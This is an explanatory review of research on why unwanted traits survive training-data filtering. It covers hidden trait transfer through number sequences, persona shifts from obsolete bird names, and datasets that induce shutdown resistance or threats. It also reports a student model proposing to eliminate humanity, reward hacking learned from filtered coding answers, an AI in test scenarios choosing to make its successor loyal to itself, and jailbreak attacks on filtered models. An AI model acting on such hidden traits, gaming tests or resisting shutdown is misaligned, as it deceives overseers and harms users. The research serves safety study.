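Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes the main experiment, in which the researchers told a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. Asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose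 teacher had no favourite. Training a student on a teacher's output is called distillation, and developers often use it to make cheaper models.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, followed much the same procedure with smaller models that anyone can download. The teacher received an instruction such as "You love cats" and a request to continue a sequence like "378, 232, 489, 550". A program discarded every answer containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. The researchers then asked it 50 questions, 100 times each, and counted how often it named the animal.

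That training data contained no words, so no word list or classifier could find a mention of cats in it. Cloud and colleagues also saw preferences pass through computer code. In another test, the teacher was misaligned, meaning it tended to give harmful answers. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, but the student still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that one student, asked what it would do as ruler of the world, proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering.

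The effect is easy to lose. Nief and colleagues mostly used LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on without changing the model's original weights (the numbers that training normally adjusts). Transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the model's weights instead.

How often the student showed the trait also depended on the prompt. In one test, a Qwen model was fine-tuned with its standard opening instruction on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that instruction and 13% without it. A developer who tested the student only without the instruction would have seen little sign of the preference.

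### Why a shared starting point helps

In these experiments the teacher and student usually started as copies of the same model, with identical weights until the teacher acquired its preference. Cloud and colleagues based their explanation on this shared initialisation.

In a toy example, a teacher model has a single weight, *w*, which starts at 1. Its preference for owls is 2*w*, and the number it writes in a certain list is 3*w*. Training the teacher to prefer owls more strongly raises *w* to 1.1 and the preference from 2 to 2.2. The number it writes also rises, from 3 to 3.3, although nobody trained it to write a different number. A student with the same design and starting weight has to raise *w* to 1.1 to write 3.3, so its preference for owls also rises. If the student were built differently, with a preference of 4 − 2*w*, learning to write 3.3 would reduce its preference from 2 to 1.8.

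Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, worked out the mathematics for a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Besides ten outputs for the digits, the network has some extra "ghost" outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns from labelled digits. The student learns only to copy the teacher's ghost outputs on images of random noise, but it then recognises digits much better than chance. In simplified form, the argument for the first small step of training goes like this:

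1. Learning the digits changes the teacher's weights by *d*, a list with one number for each weight.
2. The ghost outputs depend on many of the same weights, so they change as well, by about *Jd*. Here *J* is a table of how much each ghost output changes when each weight does.
3. The student still has the old weights, so its ghost outputs differ from the teacher's by *Jd*. The training step that best reduces the squared difference is proportional to *JᵀJd*, where *Jᵀ* is the same table with its rows and columns swapped.
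4. Multiplying this step by *d*, weight by weight, and adding up the results shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction. The total is proportional to *dᵀJᵀJd*, which equals |*Jd*|². A square cannot be negative.

The student's first step therefore never moves it away from the teacher and, unless *Jd* is zero, moves it partly towards the teacher, and so towards recognising digits. If the student had started with different weights, its table would differ from the teacher's, and the total in step 4 could be negative.

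The argument gives the direction of the change but not its size. It is exact only for very small steps, and real training takes many steps. Li and colleagues argue that part of the alignment persists over a longer training run.

### Transfer between different models

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that traits can pass between language models without shared initialisation. Li and colleagues call shared initialisation a strict prerequisite, and their digit classifier results support this. Tang, Anand and Paulo used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small research models that come in versions with different starting weights or different pretraining data. As in the earlier experiments, teacher models that preferred a particular animal wrote number sequences. The researchers then measured the probability each student gave that animal after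 phrases such as "My favorite animal is the".

The controls trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the median gain among those students in percentage points. "Different data" means the same text in a different order for Pythia and a different body of text for OLMo.

| Teacher and student | Pythia: beat every control | Pythia: median gain | OLMo: beat every control | OLMo: median gain |
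|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same starting weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different starting weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Traits did transfer between different models, but usually much more weakly. The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls, so they are higher than the typical result. However, one Pythia student gained 61 points from a teacher with different starting weights and a different data order. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

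Tang and colleagues also transferred preferences while training all of a model's weights, so the effect is not confined to LoRA. They needed a different training algorithm from the usual one, which may be why Nief and colleagues saw no transfer.

It is unclear why different models share enough for this to work. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student need internal structures that connect a preference with the same small shifts in their output. Copies of one model have these structures from the start. Separate models might develop some of them by training on similar text, which would fit the weak transfer that Tang and colleagues measured.

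### What deleting tokens leaves behind

To find out what carried the preference, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. They then took sequences from a model with no added preference and replaced every number with one drawn at random according to those frequencies. The frequencies were the only information the new sequences kept from the teacher. These sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

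When earlier researchers shuffled a teacher's numbers, most of the effect disappeared, which suggested that it depended on the order of the numbers. They used larger, post-trained models. The Pythia teachers may also be a special case, because in these comparisons they typically wrote little more than one number per answer, so shuffling could hardly change the order.

When text carries a trait without mentioning it, a developer has no particular token to delete. Suppose a teacher model writes "347" in 2% of its answers instead of 1%. Each "347" is harmless, so a filter that checks tokens one at a time would remove none of them. If the developer knew the normal frequencies, they could restore them, but in OLMo that would probably leave most of the effect in place.

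A student can also learn to use a word that never appears in its training text. In a second kind of distillation, the student writes the text, the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next token, and the student adjusts its own probabilities to match. Suppose the student has written "On race day, you could", and the teacher gives "bet" a probability of 20%, which is higher than the student's. The student learns to make "bet" more likely even if it goes on to write "bring a picnic", which leaves a word filter nothing to delete.

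Tang and colleagues screened the text for the target animal and also removed 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They did this in a version of the method that uses only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Transfer fell sharply but stayed above zero when teacher and student were the same model. When a small Pythia model taught a larger one, almost none remained. They could not rule out that the remaining transfer came from other tokens related to the animal.

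For a developer who distils in this way, removing listed words from the text is not enough, but also removing them from the loss blocks much of the transfer. This second step matters because choosing a different teacher may not help much. With this method, Tang and colleagues found that transfer was not consistently stronger when the teacher and student were the same model.

Pretraining on human-written text is different because there are no probabilities from a teacher model through which a deleted word could return. This is one reason these results don't undermine Rathi and Radford's success in removing medical knowledge by hiding tokens.

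Paraphrasing the data is another possible defence. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* cites work in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal. But in *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that some traits survive both filtering and paraphrasing.

### Old bird names and other harmless-looking data

Number sequences pass on a trait only if the teacher model that generated them already has it. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed that training on harmless facts can change a model's whole persona, even when the facts don't come from a model with that persona. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Each training example asked for a species of bird, and the answer was one of 208 obsolete names for American birds from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). After fine-tuning on these examples,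 GPT-4.1 behaved like someone from the nineteenth century on subjects unrelated to birds.

One plausible explanation is that the model associated the names with the sort of writer who would use them. A name that went out of use long ago mostly appears in old books, surrounded by the opinions and manners of the time. Writing like a person of that period in general may have been the quickest way for the model to make all the answers likely. The number sequences don't seem to work like this, since a three-digit number has no obvious connection with owls.

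The effect was much weaker in models whose weights are public. When Clarke and colleagues trained two small models of this kind on the old names alone, at most 10% of answers showed the persona. They also found that the same examples could have a much larger effect as part of a different training set. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by itself may therefore wrongly conclude it is safe.

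No word list for filtering out nineteenth-century attitudes would include "Swallow-tailed Hawk". A person reading the examples one at a time would probably approve each of them, because the odd pattern is that all the names are out of date.

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen sets of training data with unexpected effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,575 more, found by automated searches. Each set contains about 150 questions with answers and made a small Qwen model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or acting distressed. One set contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

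Many of the effects also appeared in models other than the one used in the search. When the researchers trained five other models on the same data, 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. Among the datasets whose effect was hardest to predict, 53% did so.

Ye and colleagues then asked machine learning researchers to read some of the data and choose which of the eight behaviours it would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials, when guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a large OpenAI model, was right in 86%.

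Guessing scores so high because most of the datasets caused several behaviours, and any of them counted as correct. If only the behaviour the search aimed for counts, the researchers scored 21%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, and guessing would score 12.5%. Part of the model's lead on the first measure came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to encourage. It still did much better than the researchers on both measures, so having a strong model read the data before training is worthwhile.

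Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for such data, so these numbers do not measure how common it is. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not appear when the researchers retrained the model.

But developers have run into the problem by accident. Anthropic trained its model Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills. According to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, the company left that training out of the next version after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. Ye and colleagues note that the problem was discovered only after Opus 4.7 was in use. They describe the data as looking like ordinary training material, so a filter that looked for dishonest statements might not have caught it.

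### Filtered answers that still taught exploitation

A filter that keeps only good answers can also leave in the reasoning that led to them. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one wrong test each. For example, a program had to find the smallest of three numbers, but the test listed 20 as the correct answer for 10, 20 and 0. A model could pass only by exploiting the test with a special rule for that case.

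The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this required special rules, and 28% of its answers then exploited the tests. They used another model as a judge to find and delete these answers and checked many of the rest by hand, which left 146 honest solutions. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the original instruction. On new problems of the same kind, it exploited the tests significantly more often than before fine-tuning.

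The most likely cause is the reasoning that preceded each solution. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In the three-number example, the model considered working around the faulty test before it wrote an honest program. Since the training examples no longer included the instruction to pass at all costs, the model learned to think about the tests without being told to. When the researchers left the instruction in, training on the same answers made exploitation less common.

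Hidden signals like those found in number sequences may have contributed to the effect, but they cannot explain all of it. The researchers trained three other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o then exploited the tests more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which had often exploited them before training, did so less. But all three exploited the tests more than they did when the instruction was kept in the training data. The researchers did not train a model on the solutions without the reasoning, which would have been the clearest way to separate the two explanations.

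Much of this therefore comes from text that the filter missed. The filter checked only the finished program, so it kept passages that expressed an interest in gaming the tests. A developer who deletes answers that encourage gambling could make the same mistake by keeping text that discusses at length which horse to bet on before recommending a picnic.

### Whether this is relocation

None of these cases is relocation, because no substitute takes the place of a suppressed word. The students in the owl experiment name the owl outright, so counting that word would reveal the preference immediately. The relocated share cannot be calculated for them, because the listed word becomes more common instead of less. The filter also did not push the preference into the numbers, which already carried it when the teacher wrote them.

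Subliminal learning is also unlikely to explain why a model suggests "a flutter" after a developer has filtered its pretraining data. The experiments fine-tuned already trained models on thousands of examples from a single teacher, while a collection of web pages mixes text from many people and models. The developer should first look for indirect evidence and text that the filter missed.

The risk is greater in post-training, where developers often use answers that another model wrote or selected. They need to check where this data came from as well as its content. Cloud and colleagues similarly suggest, in a passage that Live Science quotes, that safety evaluations may have to cover the origins of models and data.

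If a teacher model encourages gambling, deleting the answers that mention gambling does not make the rest of its answers safe, especially for a student built from the same model. Using a teacher without the trait is safer than filtering the output of one that has it. It therefore helps to record which model produced each batch of data, what instructions it had at the time, and whether that model shows the unwanted trait.

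Knowing where data came from can be useful even when no model wrote it. The bird names would have looked less harmless to someone who knew they all came from a book published in 1838. But not every problem can be found this way. Anthropic presumably knew where its business-skills training had come from, and it still had to discover the dishonesty from the model's behaviour.

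## Filtering out a tendency, and what can be done instead

Much of the research on filtering out a tendency concerns toxicity, which researchers usually define as language rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Filtering has made models less toxic but worse at recognising toxic text, and some filtered models were easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. Several groups have therefore tried keeping the unwanted text and changing how the model learns from it.

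Developers still filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from a pretraining corpus. Beam's developers also trained a separate copy of the model on safety examples and used it as one of two teachers for the finished model.

### What toxicity filters reduced and what they cost

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, which had already been filtered with a word list to remove pages containing obscene words. They scored the remaining documents with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier trained on online comments, and deleted those that scored above a threshold. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents.

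They then had each model continue 100,000 openings taken from web text, 25 times each. When the opening was toxic, the model trained on ordinary C4 wrote at least one toxic continuation 87% of the time, compared with 41% for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. For harmless openings, the rates were 44% and 17%.

The same classifier had chosen the deletions and produced these scores, so a model that insulted people in ways the classifier misses would have appeared to improve. Welbl and colleagues therefore also asked people, who can recognise an insult in any wording, to rate a sample of the continuations. Their ratings fell along with the classifier's. In a further test with tweets as openings, the average human rating, from 0 to 1, fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for English typical of white Americans. Each figure is based on only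 100 continuations, so neither fall is conclusive by itself. But the human ratings together suggest that the filter reduced the rudeness and did not just move it into other words.

The classifier also overestimated the remaining toxicity. After the strongest measures, the raters judged most of the continuations with very high toxicity scores to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5.

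The strictest filter made the model about as bad at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Filtering worsened prediction more for tweets in African-American English, which the unfiltered model already predicted less well, than for tweets in white Americans' English. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models were worse at predicting text about female actors than text about male actors.

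In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern when they detoxified a finished GPT-2 model instead of filtering its pretraining data. One method raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to 2.1 times its original level on harmless tweets in white Americans' English and to 4.3 times on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

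Toxicity classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mark it as toxic, and a lot of abuse names the minority it is aimed at. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the names of minorities as signs of toxicity. If a developer uses it as a filter, it will delete inoffensive writing in the dialect or about those minorities.

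Filtering also made the models less useful for detecting toxicity. When Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on the internal activity of their most strictly filtered model, its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model. According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that toxicity filtering made toxic output less likely but left models worse at identifying toxicity and at generalising. This is a drawback for a developer who wants a model to moderate a forum or detect abuse from users.

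### Adding toxic text on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tried the opposite of filtering. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, and they trained two models at each percentage.

They expected toxic text to give the model a cleaner internal representation of toxicity. A language model seems to represent many concepts as directions in its internal activity. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, as an arrow of length 1, Li and colleagues define the concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

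entanglement of *i* = the maximum of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

This measure is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. If the direction for toxicity largely overlapped with the one for blunt medical language, for example, suppressing toxicity would also damage the model's medical writing. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, rare patterns were unusually entangled, and adding more examples of them reduced their entanglement towards the average.

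The larger models showed signs of the same thing. Linear probes told toxic from harmless text about one percentage point more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained on C4 alone. The average gain was small, but probes on more of the 4chan model's attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) reached high accuracy.

Li and colleagues then used these heads to control the models through a technique called steering, shifting the activity of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while a model was writing. The table shows the average toxicity of the output for prompts from the ToxiGen collection, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model's loss on ordinary web text. A lower loss means better prediction.

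| Steering | C4 only: toxicity | C4 only: loss | With 10% 4chan: toxicity | With 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan text made the model more toxic, as expected. With even weak steering, it became much less toxic than the clean model. Strong steering harmed the 4chan model's predictions more, so comparing the two models at the same steering strength overstates its advantage. It still has an advantage when loss is taken into account, because the clean model's toxicity fell to 19.8 only at a loss of 2.88, while the 4chan model's toxicity was already below 19.8 at a loss of 2.65. On a second set of prompts, the gap under weak steering was smaller, with toxicity of 24.8 for the clean model and 20.1 for the 4chan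 model.

The benefit extended beyond steering. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5. After fine-tuning on sample answers instead, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6. The 4chan model was also harder to attack. Li and colleagues used a program that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, these attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. Toxicity under steering rose again when the share of 4chan text went above 10%.

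Perspective API scored the output here too, but no human raters checked the scores. A steered model that had switched to politer insults could still have scored low, so this experiment is weaker evidence than Welbl and colleagues' that the tendency itself had gone. The method also works only while steering is on. Anyone who downloaded the model and ran it without steering would get more toxic text than from the model trained on C4 alone.

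### Filtered models that complied more often

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that filtering has a drawback in how models respond to harmful requests. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, one on all the text and another only on text that scored 0. They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests. Finally, they fine-tuned them on school maths problems to test whether the refusals would hold, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken them.

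After the maths training, the model trained on all the text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the model trained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%. Maini and colleagues suggest that the second model complied more often because its training data had no unsafe text from which to learn how to respond. The difference is only five percentage points, and the test measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, not how often it produces harmful content unprompted.

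O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on a filtered and an unfiltered model from that project. The filtered model was slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers but much more vulnerable to prompts that opened with several examples of harmful requests and compliant answers. They caution that results from such small models may not hold for large ones.

### Why a tendency might survive

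These results puzzled O'Brien and colleagues, whose own filter had kept biological knowledge out of a model even under heavy attack. Maini and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, had argued that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues propose that this is true of tendencies but not of precise knowledge, which a filter can remove by deleting the few documents that contain it.

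Compliance with requests is far more common in the training text. Every page where one person asks a question and another answers it is an example, and the model can learn the habit from these pages. A few examples in the prompt are then enough to make the model comply. A filtered model may also have seen too little harmful text to recognise when it should refuse.

O'Brien and colleagues describe this as speculation, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it well. Welbl and colleagues' filter more than halved toxic continuations of toxic openings, so filtering can reduce a tendency. That result is still consistent with a narrower claim, that filtering can make a behaviour rarer without making it hard to bring back. Somebody has to supply the facts to bring back missing knowledge, whereas a rude prompt may be enough to bring back rudeness.

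Rathi and Radford's refusal experiment fits the distinction between knowledge and tendencies less well. Refusing is a tendency, and they taught it to models that lacked the same medical knowledge. Hiding medical tokens had made refusal easier to teach, while deleting medical documents had made it harder. The distinction doesn't predict that difference.

Their own explanation, that the model recognises medical questions by the unfamiliar tokens in them, is more convincing. Document filtering probably made this clue unreliable by leaving medical passages in the documents it kept. Toxic text rarely contains unfamiliar tokens. For example, the model has read every word of the insult "People like you should stay at home" thousands of times in harmless sentences.

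The results may depend on whether the unwanted text has its own vocabulary. Technical knowledge usually has one, unlike most tendencies, which would make the two explanations hard to tell apart. The biology models also had four times as many parameters as Maini and colleagues' models, the filters worked differently, and one test measured factual knowledge while the other counted refusals. A fair comparison would filter the same corpus once for a body of knowledge and once for a tendency, train a model on each version, and attack both models in the same way.

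### Labelling the unwanted text

If deleting unwanted text leaves a model unable to recognise it, a developer can keep the text and label it. Korbak and colleagues did this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They scored each sentence or line of the training text, then put a "good" marker before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. After training, they started the model's text with the "good" marker. In the toxicity tests, they also stopped the model from writing either marker.

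A model trained like this can still write the bad text, but does so only when given the "bad" marker. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that someone with the model's weights can manipulate the markers to bring back the unwanted behaviour.

Labels don't solve the problem of missed text either. If the classifier misses the tipster's column that recommends a flutter, the column gets a "good" marker, and the model learns to suggest a flutter in its "good" mode. In that mode, it has much the same problem as a model trained on a filtered corpus.

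Maini and colleagues scattered a single warning marker through unsafe passages. As the model writes, a search procedure compares possible continuations and drops the half most likely to lead to the marker. Combined with the rewritten text described below, training with the marker reduced compliance after the maths problems to about 8%. When they introduced the marker only after pretraining, compliance was about 30%.

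### Letting a model read without imitating

Wang and colleagues' own method is called SLUNG, short for "selective loss to understand but not generate". A classifier marks risky tokens, which stay in the text so that the model can read them, but training does not reward the model for predicting them. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, the loss for that token is:

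- −log *p* for an ordinary token, as in normal training
- 0 for a risky token in the masked version
- −log(1 − *p*) for a risky token in the "unlikelihood" version, which penalises the model for expecting it

With natural logarithms, the last of these is about 0.1 when the model gives a risky token a probability of 10%, and about 2.3 when the probability is 90%. In every version, the model still has to predict the ordinary words that follow an insult, such as the insulted person's reply, and understanding the insult helps it do so.

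The researchers tested this in the last 4 billion tokens of OLMo 1B's pretraining, replacing about 5% of them with Reddit discussions that had failed a toxicity filter. Ordinary training on these discussions made the model more toxic and better at recognising toxicity. Models trained with either version of SLUNG produced much less toxic output than the ordinarily trained model and recognised toxicity even better. Training only on the harmless sentences from the same discussions did not improve recognition, so the model had to read the toxic ones. The unlikelihood version also made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit comments.

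Masking is the same technique as Rathi and Radford's first way of filtering tokens, which kept out less medical knowledge than hiding the tokens did. That is a fault if the developer wants the model to be ignorant, but here the model is meant to keep the knowledge. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models on documents about invented people and things and marked the names as risky. The models could answer questions about these people and things but avoided writing their names.

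That result shows a risk of using the method with a word list, because a model can stop using a word and keep everything it knows about what the word refers to. If a developer marks "bet" as risky and leaves "flutter" unmarked, the model learns about gambling from both but learns to write only "flutter". The unlikelihood version could itself move the behaviour into other words, because lowering the probability of "bet" has to raise the probability of something else, most likely other words that fit the sentence.

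### Rewriting it with context

Maini and colleagues also had a language model rewrite risky text to explain the danger or the history. One web page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with a caption noting that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and why it was wrong.

They added their new material in stages and measured compliance after the maths training each time:

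| Training text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Everything, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten risky text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus conversations in which an assistant refuses | 25.1% |
| The same, plus articles on why the requests are harmful | 20.0% |

They made the refusals and articles from the most harmful pages, which they thought too toxic to rewrite directly. Each stage builds on the ones before it, so each drop might be larger or smaller if the stages were in a different order.

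Rewriting keeps words such as "lynching", which a word list would filter out, and changes the attitude around them. This makes sense if the target is a tendency, but it would be a poor way to remove knowledge, because the trained model still learns the facts. The rewriting model's output also becomes training data, so that model may pass on traits of its own.

### Adding examples of the wanted behaviour

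A developer can also keep the unwanted text and add text that shows better behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared this with deletion. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from stories and articles about misbehaving AI, and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed only in their text about AI.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The filtered corpus left out documents that a word list had flagged, which were 9.3% of the main pretraining data. For the other two corpora, the researchers had language models write documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and either does the right thing or doesn't. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.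 They were designed to match the scenarios drawn from articles, and the researchers held back the scenarios drawn from textbooks to test whether the lesson carried over.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI deleted | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

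Adding good examples reduced bad choices by 36 points on the article scenarios, and deletion reduced them by 14. Doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. The word list removed most discussion of AI, harmless or not, so the deletion result doesn't quite show the effect of removing only bad stories. The added documents also closely resembled the test, since they described AI systems weighing the same kinds of choice. But bad choices fell just as steeply on the textbook scenarios, which had no matching documents.

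Picking at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model may have had little consistent preference that Tice and colleagues could correct. The evidence that bad stories make models worse is weak, because adding more of them only brought the model to chance level on one set of scenarios and changed nothing on the other.

The gains mostly lasted through post-training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still made bad choices 34% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model that had read extra stories of bad AI also did better than the unfiltered one, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that unwanted text can make a behaviour easier to train away. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Average scores across seven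 tests of general ability fell by two to four points.

These results show which of two answers a small model prefers, not what it would do with real tools, and Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general.

Even so, a word list reduced a tendency by 14 to 18 points here, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that filtering works only on knowledge. The result makes more sense if filtering depends on distinctive vocabulary. Writing about AI uses recognisable terms, so a list can find most of it, but no list could find most of the text from which a model learns to be rude.

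Adding examples can also make substitutes rarer, whereas deletion can make them more common. In the earlier race-day example, 60 passages recommended a bet, 10 a flutter and 30 a picnic, and deleting the 60 raised suggestions of a flutter from 10% to 25%. If the developer instead adds 300 passages that recommend a picnic, bets fall from 60% of suggestions to 15% and flutters from 10% to 2.5%. The developer doesn't need to know that "flutter" is a word for a bet. The model can still recommend either one to a user who asks for a tip.

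## Banning wording in a model that already has the behaviour

Developers often notice an unwanted phrase only after training a model. Filtering the corpus would require training a new model from scratch, so they usually ban the phrase instead. They can tell the model not to use it, block it while the model is writing, or train the model further to avoid it.

A pretraining filter removes some of the text from which a model would have learned an idea. A finished model has already learned the idea and many ways to express it, so blocking one phrase leaves the idea and the other wordings in place.

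### Where the probability goes

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all tokens

To block a token, a program sets its score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. The other scores don't change, so the probability of each remaining token is divided by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the blocked token's original probability. The remaining probabilities therefore rise but keep the same proportions to one another.

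The illustrative figures below show what a model might write after "The favourite looks good at 5–1, so have a". They treat each word as one token.

| Next word | No ban | "Bet" banned | "Bet" and "flutter" banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| bet | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| flutter | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| punt | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| look | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| drink | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| Any of the three gambling words | 88% | 70% | 40% |

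Banning "bet" removes 60 points of gambling talk, but "flutter" and "punt" gain 42, a relocated share of 70%. In the earlier race-day example the share was only a quarter, because a picnic was also a likely suggestion. The share is higher here because the sentence already starts as a betting tip, and most of the words that could finish it are gambling words.

A second ban, on "flutter", helps more than the first, but the developer has to know that the word can mean a bet. The model can also finish the tip with ordinary words, such as "have a tenner on it", and blocking "tenner" or "on" would damage a lot of harmless writing.

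### Playing Taboo with blocked words

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using the most obvious words for it, and the other players try to guess it. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) had two small language models play the game in Italian with 194 cards. The study compared several ways of enforcing the ban, which also covered words that shared a root with a forbidden word.

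The simplest ban was an instruction that listed the forbidden words. A stricter ban blocked every token that could begin a forbidden word or a related word. This also blocked common words. One card's forbidden list included the phrase "per la miseria", so the program treated "per" and "la" (Italian for "for" and "the") as forbidden and blocked 2,171 tokens. A less restrictive version let the model write freely, checked each finished word, and then replaced any that broke the rules.

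To test whether the descriptions still worked, the researchers showed them, without the card, to a judge model. They counted a description as a success if the first token of the target word was among the judge's ten most likely guesses. The table shows the results for descriptions by Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The judges were Gemma itself and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model.

| Ban on Gemma's wording | Kept the rules | Gemma guessed the target | gpt-oss guessed the target |
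|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Instruction | 91.2% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Words replaced during writing | 96.4% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Internal features suppressed | 55.7% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

Every ban made the target harder to guess, as expected when the forbidden words are the best clues. But the bans removed much less of the meaning than of the wording. With tokens blocked in advance, Gemma broke the rules on almost no cards, yet as a judge it still identified the target on 34 cards, compared with 48 without a ban.

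Blocking also preserved more of the meaning than the instruction did. Candussio and colleagues suggest that blocking forces a model into less obvious but more precise paraphrases, while an instruction makes its descriptions vague. Human readers also did best with the descriptions produced under blocking, guessing 38% of the targets, compared with 23% when the model had only received the instruction.

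A ban can even push a model towards a word its developer least wants to see. With the obvious clues banned, the target word was one of the most likely words left, and the instructions didn't tell the models to avoid it, although saying it ruins the game. When gpt-oss reasoned before answering, it gave away the target word in 4.1% of its descriptions without a ban, 7.7% with tokens blocked in advance and 12.4% with words replaced during writing.

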